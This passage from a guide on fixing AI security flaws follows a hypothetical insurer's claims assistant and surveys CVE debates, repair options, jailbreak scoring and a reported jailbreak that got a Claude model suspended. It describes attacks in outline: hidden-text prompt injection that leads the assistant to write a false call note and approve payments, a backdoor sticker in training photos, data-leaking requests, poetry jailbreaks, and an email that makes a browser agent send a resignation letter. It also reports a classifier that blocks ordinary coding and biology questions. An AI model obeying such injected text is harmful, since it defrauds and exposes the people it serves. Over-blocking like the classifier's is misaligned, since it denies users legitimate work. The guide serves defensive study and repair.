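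A compensating control can also delay the patch, which seems less urgent once the firewall rule is in place. Six months later, a new engineer may delete the rule because nobody remembers what it was for. Each control therefore needs an owner, an end date and a link to the flaw it covers. Before removing the control, the engineers should install the patch, run the exploit from inside the firewall to confirm that it fails, and replace every key the server held while it was open to attack.

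## Repairing the model and its safeguards

After engineers patch the inference server, they can rerun the exploit to confirm that it fails, and they can expect it to keep failing. Repairing the claims assistant is less conclusive, because even if it has learned to ignore a hidden instruction, it might still follow a reworded version.

### Why a model failure rarely has a patch

A fault in a model is usually harder to correct in isolation than a faulty line in a program. The weights that lead the assistant to obey a garage's hidden text probably also help it follow customers' legitimate requests, so training it to ignore the hidden text can also make it worse at following those requests.

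In July 2022, research centres at Georgetown and Stanford universities held a workshop on whether security teams could manage flaws in machine-learning models with their existing procedures. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports that these flaws generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict before training ends. Retraining may cost too much or be impossible. It can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and it rarely guarantees that no new vulnerability has appeared.

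A "patch" is hard to define for a model. Engineers usually mean retraining the model until the vulnerability is gone, but they can't test every input to confirm this. Musser and colleagues cite research in which formal definitions of such a patch failed to guarantee that the flaw had been removed. It can also be unclear whether there is a flaw to remove. For example, people expect sunglasses to confuse a face-recognition system, and an insurance claimant who photographs a dented door in bad light may lower the fraud score unintentionally.

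Repairs may not carry over between copies of a model. The insurer tuned its language model on old claims letters, so if the original developer publishes a more resistant version, the insurer has to repeat the tuning on it and test the result.

### The dispute over CVE identifiers

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers like other vulnerabilities. They began with a notice from the CERT Coordination Center about gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps. In it, the center warns that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give any answer the attackers choose. Under the CVE scheme's rules, the flaw seemed to deserve a single identifier covering every affected product, because nobody knew a secure way to use the method.

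Several of the researchers and their colleagues nevertheless preferred to list the flaw in gradient descent as a weakness. Weaknesses are catalogued separately in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which describes general kinds of mistake, while a CVE usually identifies one flaw in one product. Gradient descent has no owner who is responsible for fixing it. Many organisations also require their staff to fix every known CVE promptly, but the only known remedy here was to add other layers of defence. The worst-case severity score was 10.0, the maximum, because the method might be used to steer a car, and the researchers thought this score was probably unreasonable.

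Spring and colleagues then considered giving CVE identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two widely used person detectors. Focusing on a specific model and attack let them suggest specific mitigations, such as making people wear a uniform or switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern. But every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have had an open CVE with no date for a fix. They explained that researchers did not know "what lines of code to change or different algorithm to use", and they made no firm recommendation.

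Participants in the 2022 workshop discussed the consequences of what Musser and colleagues call "unpatchability". Researchers who find a software flaw commonly keep it secret until the supplier has a patch ready. One participant argued that flaws without a patch called for more secrecy, because publishing them helps attackers. Another replied that secrecy is useful mainly because it gives the supplier time to write a patch, so if no patch is coming, users should be told about the flaw so they can protect themselves. The participants didn't settle this, but they agreed that existing security procedures could probably be extended to cover many model flaws and that a separate set wasn't justified.

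### What has changed since 2022

In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one CVE for a flaw in a machine-learning model, the one in Proofpoint's email filter. The CVE scheme's organisers have since paid more attention to AI, but mostly to the products built around models. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, gained the right to assign CVE identifiers in December 2023 (HiddenLayer, 2023). Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* reports that a CVE working group on AI formed in August 2024. The group concluded early on that a prompt injection that merely gets past a detector should generally not receive a CVE, but that one that exposes personal data could. Minutes of the CVE Board record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than the models themselves.

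Prompt injection also has its own entry in the weakness catalogue, CWE-1427, which a security researcher submitted in June 2024, according to CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer-incident centre. CIRCL's *CWE-1427* warns that a model often cannot tell which instructions are malicious. A product can still have a fix, as with a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that has a CVE record under this weakness. CIRCL lists the affected releases, such as those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so an administrator can check the version number and update.

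NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a fooled model to a database that runs a malicious query exactly as designed, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through. It argues that a model should get a CVE only if it has failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and if the identifier would help users find and fix that particular model. The one likely exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because the altered weights are a distinct file that users can look for and replace.

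The argument is persuasive for general-purpose language models but less so for models that perform a security task. A fraud classifier that accepts a faked photograph has failed at its job. Spring and colleagues mention CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID. Apple fixed it by improving the machine-learning models and released no details, but users still had an identifier, an affected product and an update to install.

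The rules that Spring and colleagues examined exclude products that nobody outside the company can license or obtain, so the insurer's own classifier will never get a CVE. Its security team therefore needs its own numbered list of model failures, each with an owner and a record of what was tried.

### Flaws that ordinary code can fix

Some failures that involve a model can be fixed with a conventional patch. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of three public databases that found 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source components used in AI software. Five security researchers then checked each flaw and found only 41 where an attack depended on something a language model did, such as writing a database query or choosing a tool. Another 75 were in systems built around language models, but attackers could exploit them without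 involving the model.

The table sorts the 41 flaws by what the software does with the model's output. The last column gives the results for the study's most successful automated repair method, a programming agent called OpenHands running on GPT-5.2-Codex.

| What happens to the model's output | Flaws | Repaired by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs it as code or as a formula | 20 | 15 |
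| A database runs it as a query | 7 | 2 |
| It selects a tool or supplies the tool's settings | 7 | 2 |
| A web page or chat window displays it | 4 | 1 |
| Other code interprets its structure and acts on it | 3 | 2 |

Human developers had fixed all 41 flaws in ordinary code, changing a median of 43 lines, usually in one file. The other 75 flaws took a median of 14 lines. Such fixes may not exist for every model failure, because the databases mostly record flaws in named software products and the researchers needed a corrected version of each program for their tests. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write something harmful may involve no later step, such as a query or a payment, where a programmer could add a check.

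Ma and colleagues tested five repair agents, each with four models. A repair counted only if the program still built, every attack failed and every legitimate function still worked. On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws and 36.6% of the other 75. The gap may partly reflect other differences between the groups. Before adjustment, the odds of repairing one of the 41 were 0.58 times the odds for one of the 75. Adjusting for all the factors the researchers considered raised the ratio to 0.78, but they give no margin of error for it.

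The most common failure was a patch that left part of the attack working. Many other failed patches stopped the attack but broke something legitimate. In one case, a language model wrote database queries, and an attacker could get the model to use the ATTACH command to create files on the server. The agent's patch searched each query for dangerous words, so it also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The developers had instead configured the database to block the action, however the query was written.

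The tests fed prepared malicious outputs to each program and never called a live model, so they can't measure how easily an attacker could get a model to produce such outputs. This is an advantage when judging a code fix, because a program that passes will resist those outputs even if the attacker completely controls the model.

### Comparing the repairs

When ordinary code can't fix the problem, or the fix will take time, the insurer has seven other options. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for this kind of company.

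| Repair | Speed | Reach to new variants | Side effects | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a pattern | Hours | Low, since attackers can reword | Stops genuine messages that match | Replay the attack with many rewordings, then run ordinary emails |
| Change the model's instructions | Minutes to hours | Low and hard to predict | May make the model too cautious | Run each test many times before and after the change |
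| Retrain a safeguard classifier | Days to weeks | Moderate, and best for attacks like the training examples | More false alarms | Use attacks kept out of training, adaptive attacks and harmless lookalikes |
| Retrain the model on attacks | Weeks or longer | Moderate, though adaptive attackers may still succeed | Can affect any other behaviour | Run the full regression suite, ordinary tasks and adaptive attacks |
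| Remove a tool or permission | Minutes | Complete for that action, none for other harms | Staff must do the work | Request the action directly and confirm that the system refuses |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Good only if a recent change caused the weakness | Old flaws return and improvements are lost | Replay the attack, along with attacks fixed since that version |
| Withdraw the system | Minutes | Complete for attacks through that system | The service stops | Check that no copy or old address still responds |

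Repairs that remove a capability from the model still work when an attacker rewords the attack. Removing the payment tool, for example, prevents a payment whether the attacker hides the instructions in white text, an image or Welsh. Other repairs depend on the model or a filter recognising the attack, which they have already failed to do once.

Changing the instructions takes almost no effort, but written warnings did not protect the web agents that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested. The insurer can still try a better instruction while it prepares a stronger fix, as long as it measures the effect.

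Retraining a safeguard classifier is usually easier than retraining the model, because the classifier is a separate program and the assistant's replies stay the same unless the classifier blocks them. However, the retrained classifier may start to block harmless content that resembles the attack, as a retrained WARD detector did with many pop-ups.

Retraining the model can seem to work until someone adapts the attack, as happened with MetaSecAlign. It may still be worth doing to protect against careless attackers, but it can't be the only protection for a payment.

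The repairs also need different amounts of testing. A handful of requests is enough to confirm that the payment service refuses the assistant's credentials, because the code follows the same rule each time. Testers need about 300 independent examples with no misses to support a claim that a retrained classifier misses fewer than 1% of a certain kind of attack. They can't reuse the training examples, because the classifier may have memorised them.

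### Repairing the improper payment

Suppose a real garage has carried out the worked scenario, using the assistant's false note about a phone call to get its account approved and collect £1,980 in a day.

The insurer should first remove the assistant's permission to make payments. If the assistant normally makes 300 payments a day and each takes a person four minutes, processing them by hand adds 20 hours of work a day, which staff can sustain for a week or two but not indefinitely. The assistant could still write more false notes, so the engineers should also stop it writing to claim files and search those files for notes it has already written. They must also delete any copies of those notes from the retrieval store, because retraining won't remove them.

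The main repair is a change to ordinary code. The approval program can require a call record from the telephone system before it accepts a new account, and it can label everything the assistant writes as unverified. An engineer can test this by submitting a false confirmation directly, without using the model, much as Ma and colleagues replayed malicious outputs. Once the program rejects the false confirmation, the garage can't get an account approved with a false note in any language. The garage could still trick a person on the telephone or inflate its bills.

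A filter that blocks text matching its background would stop the garage's original document within hours. The engineers should add it too, because the garage may have sent the same template many times, but they shouldn't record the flaw as fixed just because the filter is in place. Rolling back is worth considering only if the previous version ignores the hidden text in the same documents, which the engineers can check quickly by replaying them.

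Retraining the input classifier can follow over the next few weeks. The training set should include rewritten versions of the garage's document and many honest estimates that contain instructions, such as "pay within 30 days". If the new classifier raises the share of honest emails held from 0.5% to 2%, an insurer that receives 10,000 honest emails a day will hold 200 of them instead of 50. The insurer could limit the disruption by applying the stricter setting only to emails that would lead to a new payee. When the payment tool returns, a lower daily limit for the first month would cap losses from anything the tests missed.

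If the engineers can't tell how many claim files contain false notes, the insurer should withdraw the whole assistant until they can.

### Repairing the photo classifier

The photo classifier has no written instructions to change, and the best repair depends on how the attacker fooled it. For the garage that got its small sticker into the training photographs, the insurer can return to the last version trained before that garage's photographs arrived, then train a new one without them. Rolling back works well here because the weakness entered at a known time. If the records don't show which garage supplied which photographs, the engineers may have to go back much further and lose months of training on newer frauds.

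To check the repair, engineers can paste the sticker onto photographs of known frauds and compare the scores with and without it. They should also try a few ordinary stickers, since covering part of a picture may change its score even without a backdoor. If only the garage's sticker produces a large drop, the backdoor is still there. A rule that sends every photograph with this sticker to a person for review is a useful stopgap, but it won't catch a second trigger that nobody has noticed.

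A claimant who edits the pixels of a faked photograph presents a different problem, because earlier versions of the classifier are likely to have the same weakness. The insurer could retrain the classifier on edited photographs, but it would then have to retest the classifier's other defences because of the conflicts found in the Landseer experiments.

Changes outside the model may help more, such as the infrared cameras Spring and colleagues suggested. The insurer could require claimants to take photographs in its own app, which would send them straight from the camera and leave little chance to edit them. Someone could still photograph a picture on a screen, so for larger claims an engineer might inspect the car. The insurer can also stop showing outsiders the exact fraud score. Both changes make the classifier harder to attack, though not more robust.

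### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a government and a developer disagreed about the seriousness of a failed safeguard. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

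Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, after the US government learned of the researchers' findings, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order, effective immediately. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or a second model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

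The government's reasons are known only in outline. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, which by Anthropic's account cited national security authorities. Anthropic said the concern was that people could bypass its controls against misuse. That concern is easy to understand, because Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. Three days after Fable 5's release, officials had evidence that at least one of those safeguards could fail. They may not have been able to tell from a single report what else the method could bypass, and waiting to find out would have left the model available to hostile users abroad.

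Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic complained it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic added that its classifiers deliberately block many probably harmless requests to leave a safety margin, and that the Amazon researchers had obtained only routine defensive work within that margin.

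If Anthropic is right, attackers could get everything in the reported results elsewhere. The comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked. Anthropic states that the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but its announcement includes no test results to support this. The government published no evidence that the method was more dangerous than Anthropic claimed.

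Anthropic and the government then worked on a repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect and block the reported behaviour. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which discloses a link to Amazon's board, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that day about "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

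Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A false alarm therefore disrupts the user less than a refusal would, but false alarms became more common in ordinary coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained of restricted coding tasks and blocked questions about basic biology. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier.

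The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 99% figure. If the classifier missed one attempt in 200, its measured success rate would be 99.5%, but its true miss rate could still be above 2%. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rate and no results for reworded versions of the technique or for attackers who adapt to the new classifier. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". The announcement doesn't describe the researchers' methods or results.

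Anthropic describes a new classifier but no retraining of the underlying model, so the model presumably still has the abilities that worried the government, and the classifier blocks their use. The company says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects people to find more of them in Fable 5. At the end of June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. It has since invited outside researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

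## From test finding to verified fix

Choosing a repair is one step in a process that begins when someone reports a failure and ends when a manager decides whether the repaired system can go live. Failures often survive because a step before or after that choice goes wrong. For example, an engineer may be unable to reproduce the attack, or may close the case after testing a fix only once. A written record at each step lets the next person, and later an auditor, check what happened.

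### One finding, step by step

Suppose a tester, using a copy of the system with invented customers, poses as a policyholder and emails the claims assistant about a neck injury. One line in an attached letter asks for details of a similar claim "for comparison". The assistant replies with a description of another customer's back injury, including his employer and home town. The output rule that looks for other people's policy numbers doesn't block the reply, which contains none.

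The tester opens a finding record with the email, the letter, the reply and the versions of the model, instructions and filters. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) recommends that such a record also name the policy the system violated and the behaviour it should have shown. Here, the policy is that the assistant may disclose only the sender's own information. Without these details, someone could later dismiss the finding by changing what counts as a failure.

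A second engineer then sends the same email to the same versions 20 times and records in a reproduction log that seven of the replies leak. If none had leaked, the engineer should have written "not reproduced" and left the case open, because an attack with a success rate as high as about 14% could plausibly fail 20 times in a row.

The severity record contains a rating and the reasons for it. Any customer can send this email, it works about a third of the time, and it exposes medical details, so the security manager rates the finding high and sets a one-week deadline. That afternoon, the engineers stop the assistant from searching old correspondence as a compensating control.

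To find the root cause, the engineers examine the assistant's prompt. The search function ranks letters by how closely they resemble the new claim, without checking which customer they belong to. When the engineers remove the other customer's letter from the prompt, the leak stops. When they put it back and delete the attacker's line, one reply in 20 still leaks. The engineers therefore identify the search function as the main fault, since it can expose a customer even without an attack.

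The engineers could reword the assistant's instructions, retrain the output classifier or change the search code. They chose to change the code and recorded their reason in a decision note. If the search covers only the sender's own letters, the assistant has no one else's letters to leak, however an attacker phrases the request. But the assistant then loses its examples of similar claims, so the engineers give it a small set of anonymised ones. A change record links the new code to the finding and identifies the version to restore if the change causes trouble.

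Engineers retest the system in two steps and record both in a test report. They first query the search function directly, without the model, using 50 customers' accounts. They then send the whole system the original email and variants in which the request is translated, hidden in a photograph or split between two emails. One clean reply would be weak evidence of a fix, because an attack that works 35% of the time fails 65% of the time. Ten clean replies in a row would happen only about 1% of the time if nothing had changed.

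In this case the direct test finds a gap. Letters the insurer scanned years ago have no customer number, and the new code treats them as available to everyone. The engineers change the code to exclude any letter without a number and run the whole retest again.

They then add the attack and its variants to the regression suite, along with honest emails that must still work, such as a customer asking for a copy of her own letter or a couple sharing a policy. Majumdar and Chavan express this as a contract for input filters, under which every new version must block each attack in a growing collection and allow each harmless message in another. A filter that blocks everything therefore fails. They built a demonstration in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, on top of garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. The demonstration checks only the listed cases,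 and a claim about a whole family of attacks would need its own definition and argument.

The release decision comes last, and the manager responsible for claims should make it, not the engineer who wrote the fix. The release record lists the remaining problems. The assistant still obeys some instructions in customers' letters, so that problem gets its own finding record, with an owner and a review date.

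### Changes that call for new tests

Engineers verify a fix only for the version of the claims assistant they test, and the assistant changes every few weeks. So the insurer should decide in advance which changes require a retest.

| Change | How it could reopen a weakness | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New or retuned model | It may obey instructions that the old one ignored | The whole regression suite |
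| New instructions | A sentence added for one task may weaken a warning elsewhere | Attacks and honest emails, many times each |
| New tool or permission | A harmless failure may now move money or delete files | Full scenarios that end in the new tool |
| New data source | Strangers may be able to write to it, or its records may lack a customer number | Search limits and hidden instructions in the new format |
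| Updated dependency | Files or prompts may reach the model in a different form | Document checks, then the suite |
| Newly published attack | The assistant is the same, but attackers know more | The new attack, rewritten to suit insurance claims |

Replacing the model deserves the fullest test because models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In late 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, found that attackers using prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Models with downloadable weights, like the insurer's, were generally more vulnerable. Keeping the same model doesn't guarantee that it stays safe either. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further fine-tuning disrupted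 a model's safety training, and the insurer does this kind of tuning when it adds a new year of claims letters.

A published attack can make a retest urgent even if nobody has changed the system. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes Italian researchers who got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing their requests as poetry. An insurer whose test suite contained only prose prompts would have had no evidence of whether that attack worked on its system. Testing for it can take an afternoon, and any variant that works is a new finding.

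### Reports from outsiders

Some of the most useful findings come from people outside the insurer. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes the details. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* traces the practice back about 30 years in software security. Coordinated disclosure also protects finders, who can show they acted in good faith and are less likely to face legal action. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt the process. A bug bounty adds a payment for each valid report.

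The insurer's policy should give an address for reports, list the systems that outsiders may test and promise a reply within a few days. Outsiders who test the live assistant could expose details of a real customer's injury, so the insurer could offer them the copy with invented customers. The policy should also state which reports the insurer will pay for. A model is expected to make some mistakes, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* points out that a report of one missed spam email gives a supplier little to act on. A report of a method that anyone can use to get past the spam filter is much more valuable.

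Reports about a model that a supplier hosts are harder to settle. The supplier can change the model without showing a new version number, and the finder can then no longer reproduce the problem. The two sides may also disagree about whether the behaviour was a flaw. The paper therefore proposes that developers document what each model is and isn't meant to do. It also proposes automated checks of reports and an independent panel to decide disputes.

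Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 fills part of this gap. When announcing it, Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The programme covers potential cybersecurity jailbreaks, so someone who had found a way to extract private data through prompt injection might still not know where to report it.

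Disclosure is harder when a flaw has no complete fix, because the finder and the developer can't just wait for a patch before publishing. Participants in the 2022 workshop on model flaws disagreed about whether such flaws call for more secrecy or less.

The insurer can completely fix only part of the leak in the claims assistant. It has repaired its own search code, so it can describe that fault openly. The model's developer has to deal with the base model's tendency to follow instructions in letters, so the insurer should report that problem to the developer privately and agree on a publication date, perhaps 90 days ahead. In the meantime, the insurer can warn other insurers to restrict searches to one customer's records, without sharing the text of the letter.

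### Scoring software flaws and jailbreaks

The CVSS severity score works reasonably well for the insurer's search function but poorly for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak's severity depends on what the attacker can do with the answers and whether the same technique works on other requests.

Anthropic outlined a different scale on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Fable 5, and Anthropic published a fuller draft in July. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) has four criteria:

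- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Assessors may never lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example because a single output is dangerous in itself, the jailbreak makes another open finding worse, or no fix is likely soon. A CVSS base score, by contrast, does not reflect whether a fix exists.

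| | CVSS | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A flaw in a software product | A way past a model's cybersecurity safeguards |
| Scale | 0 to 10 | CJS-0 to CJS-4 |
| Main question | How exposed is the flaw, and how much damage can it do? | What can attackers do now that they couldn't do before? |
| Effect of better attack tools elsewhere | None on the base score | Lowers the capability gain |

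The last row makes a large difference to the score. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. The same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A moving baseline keeps developers from treating every bypass as an emergency, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the scores of jailbreaks of other companies' models. If a poorly protected model will already write an attack, getting a better-protected model to write it gives attackers little extra help. Anthropic also has an interest in this design. It had just argued that the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, and such a bypass would rank at or near the bottom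 of Anthropic's own scale.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive use of its Mythos models, agreed to help develop the framework. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a similar one. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that version 1.0 of the Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework scores almost the same four criteria from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. The article calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that one came from the other. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then, so its release suggests interest in such a framework more than actual use.

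0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a different scale, which scores a technique out of ten. The share of AI companies affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models affected for 15%, the number of forbidden subjects covered for 30% and the quality of the answers for 30%. A technique that works on three of five companies and seven of ten models, covers two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality scores 6.95. A jailbreak that works on only one model, even a very capable one, scores low on two of the four parts.

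None of these scales suits the insurer's leak. CJS covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers leave out ordinary fraud and scams. The insurer could still ask the same questions about what a dishonest customer gains, how many other customers the attack reaches, how much skill it takes and how easily someone would find it by accident. It should record the attack's success rate alongside the answers, since a retest may change that rate without changing the harm.

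### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser agent

A company with enough computing power can automate much of the work between finding an attack and repairing the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated loop of this kind for the Atlas browser's agent, which reads web pages, clicks and types for the user.

The attacker in this loop is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, so it learns from which attacks succeed. It writes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the trace to revise the instruction and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they don't see the agent's reasoning.

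OpenAI reports that the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that did not appear in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacker puts an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the resignation letter.

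Engineers then train a new version of the agent against the attacker, focusing on the attacks that still work. By December 2025, OpenAI had released one such version to all Atlas users. The traces also show weaknesses outside the model, which OpenAI addresses through monitoring, safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other system safeguards. If criminals use a new technique, the company can feed it into the same loop.

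The announcement doesn't give success rates from before or after the retraining, the number of attacks the loop found, or whether the new agent refuses more legitimate tasks. Independent figures such as Gray Swan's come from testing models on a common benchmark, so they can't show how the loop affected Atlas. A demanding test would be to train a new attacker against the repaired agent, because the agent may have learned to resist only the old attacker's habits. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to defeat several defences that had seemed strong, including some that relied on training.

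The insurer could build a modest version of this loop, with its test copy as the simulator and a downloaded model as the attacker. The loop would produce findings faster than people can, and someone would have to deal with them.

### The workload

The average number of findings open at any time equals the number that arrive each month multiplied by the average time to repair one. If the claims assistant produces 12 findings a month and each takes 1.5 months:

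12 × 1.5 = 18 open findings

This holds only while the team closes as many as it receives. If it can fix only nine a month, the backlog grows by three a month:

(12 − 9) × 12 = 36 more after a year

The team would then have 54 open findings, and a new one handled in order would wait six months. If an automated attacker doubled new findings to 24 a month and the team added no engineers, the backlog would grow by 180 in a year. Before buying more testing, the insurer should therefore check whether it can repair what it already finds.

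The number of findings can also overstate the number of repairs needed. Twelve reports may describe 12 wordings of one attack, and the restricted search could close all of them. In other cases, engineers who group 12 findings by root cause may have four repairs to make. A team that records only attack texts can't see which findings share a cause, and may spend the month writing a separate filter for each.

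### Whether the fixing ever ends

Schell's complaint about the "penetrate and patch treadmill" seems to apply even more to language models, because attackers can reword a request endlessly. The Spokesman-Review quotes Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist who runs Gray Swan, as saying that determined people can get past the safeguards, "sometimes without significant effort". OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be 'solved' for browser agents* reports a similar warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised organisations to focus on reducing risk and limiting impact.

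The criticism also has a mathematical form. Majumdar and Chavan cite a proof by Vassilev that guardrails which never change will always let some attack through. In their October 2026 paper, they ask what changes if the defender keeps updating the guardrails.

They begin with a fixed list of *N* possible attacks and make three assumptions. In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being found. Engineers repair everything that testers find before the next round. Later updates never undo an earlier repair. Under these conditions the defender eventually blocks every attack on the list, and:

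P(some attack still works after *t* rounds) ≤ *N* × (1 − ε)ᵗ

If there are 1,000 attacks and each round has a 1% chance of finding each one, the formula gives at least a 95% chance that all of them have been blocked after 991 rounds. At one round a week, that takes 19 years.

Defenders need far fewer rounds of testing to stop every attack when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round tries one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair stops only the attack found, the defender needs about 7,485 rounds on average to stop them all. If the attacks fall into 20 families of equal size and each repair stops a whole family, the average is about 72 rounds.

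The result is weaker if the list keeps growing, for example because new models accept longer conversations. The defence still blocks each attack eventually, but at any given moment some other attack may work. This is how the paper reconciles its result with Vassilev's proof. Every version of the defence has a hole, though not always the same one. This is of limited help to an insurer, because a garage needs only one attack that works at the time.

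Majumdar and Chavan therefore turn to whether an attacker would bother to look for it. They use a Stackelberg game, a model in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The defender decides how much to spend on testing and on responding to incidents, and the attacker then chooses how hard to search for a weakness. Searching isn't worthwhile if:

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* ÷ *c*

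Here *m* is the rate at which the defender finds and removes weaknesses before an attack, and *μ* is the rate at which it repairs them after one. The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time that a weakness stays usable, pays *c* for each unit of search effort, and finds weaknesses at rate *r* per unit of effort.

Suppose a working attack on the claims assistant brings in £8,000 a month, and £2,000 buys enough effort to find one weakness a month on average. The right-hand side is then 8,000 × 1 ÷ 2,000 = 4. If the insurer takes 1.5 months to repair a weakness that someone is exploiting, *μ* is about 0.67, so *m* must be at least 6. The insurer would then have to find and remove each weakness within about five days on average. If it can shut down an active attack in about a week, *μ* is roughly 4 and *m* need only be 1, so the faster incident response gives testers about a month on average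 to find and remove each weakness.

Deterrence can also cost more than it saves. In the paper's simulations, defenders often do best by investing in both testing and response while still suffering some attacks. In one comparison, a defender who could invest in both was compromised as often as one who could improve only testing (58% of the time), but stayed compromised for an average of 0.25 time units instead of 0.58.

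The numbers in these simulations are illustrative and don't come from recorded attacks. The game also leaves out much that matters to the insurer. It assumes a single attacker who knows the defender's capabilities, runs no risk of arrest and weighs costs against profits, but someone who wants to embarrass the company might attack at a loss. The game also treats each weakness as a separate contest, doesn't count the harm of blocking honest customers and leaves out attackers who practise on their own copy of the machine-learning model.

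The three earlier assumptions are also hard to meet. Testers may have no chance of finding an attack in a language they never try. Majumdar and Chavan show that imperfect repairs merely lengthen the process as long as failed repairs do no damage, but retraining can damage protection that worked before. A regression suite detects such losses only for the attacks it contains.

### Raising the attacker's costs

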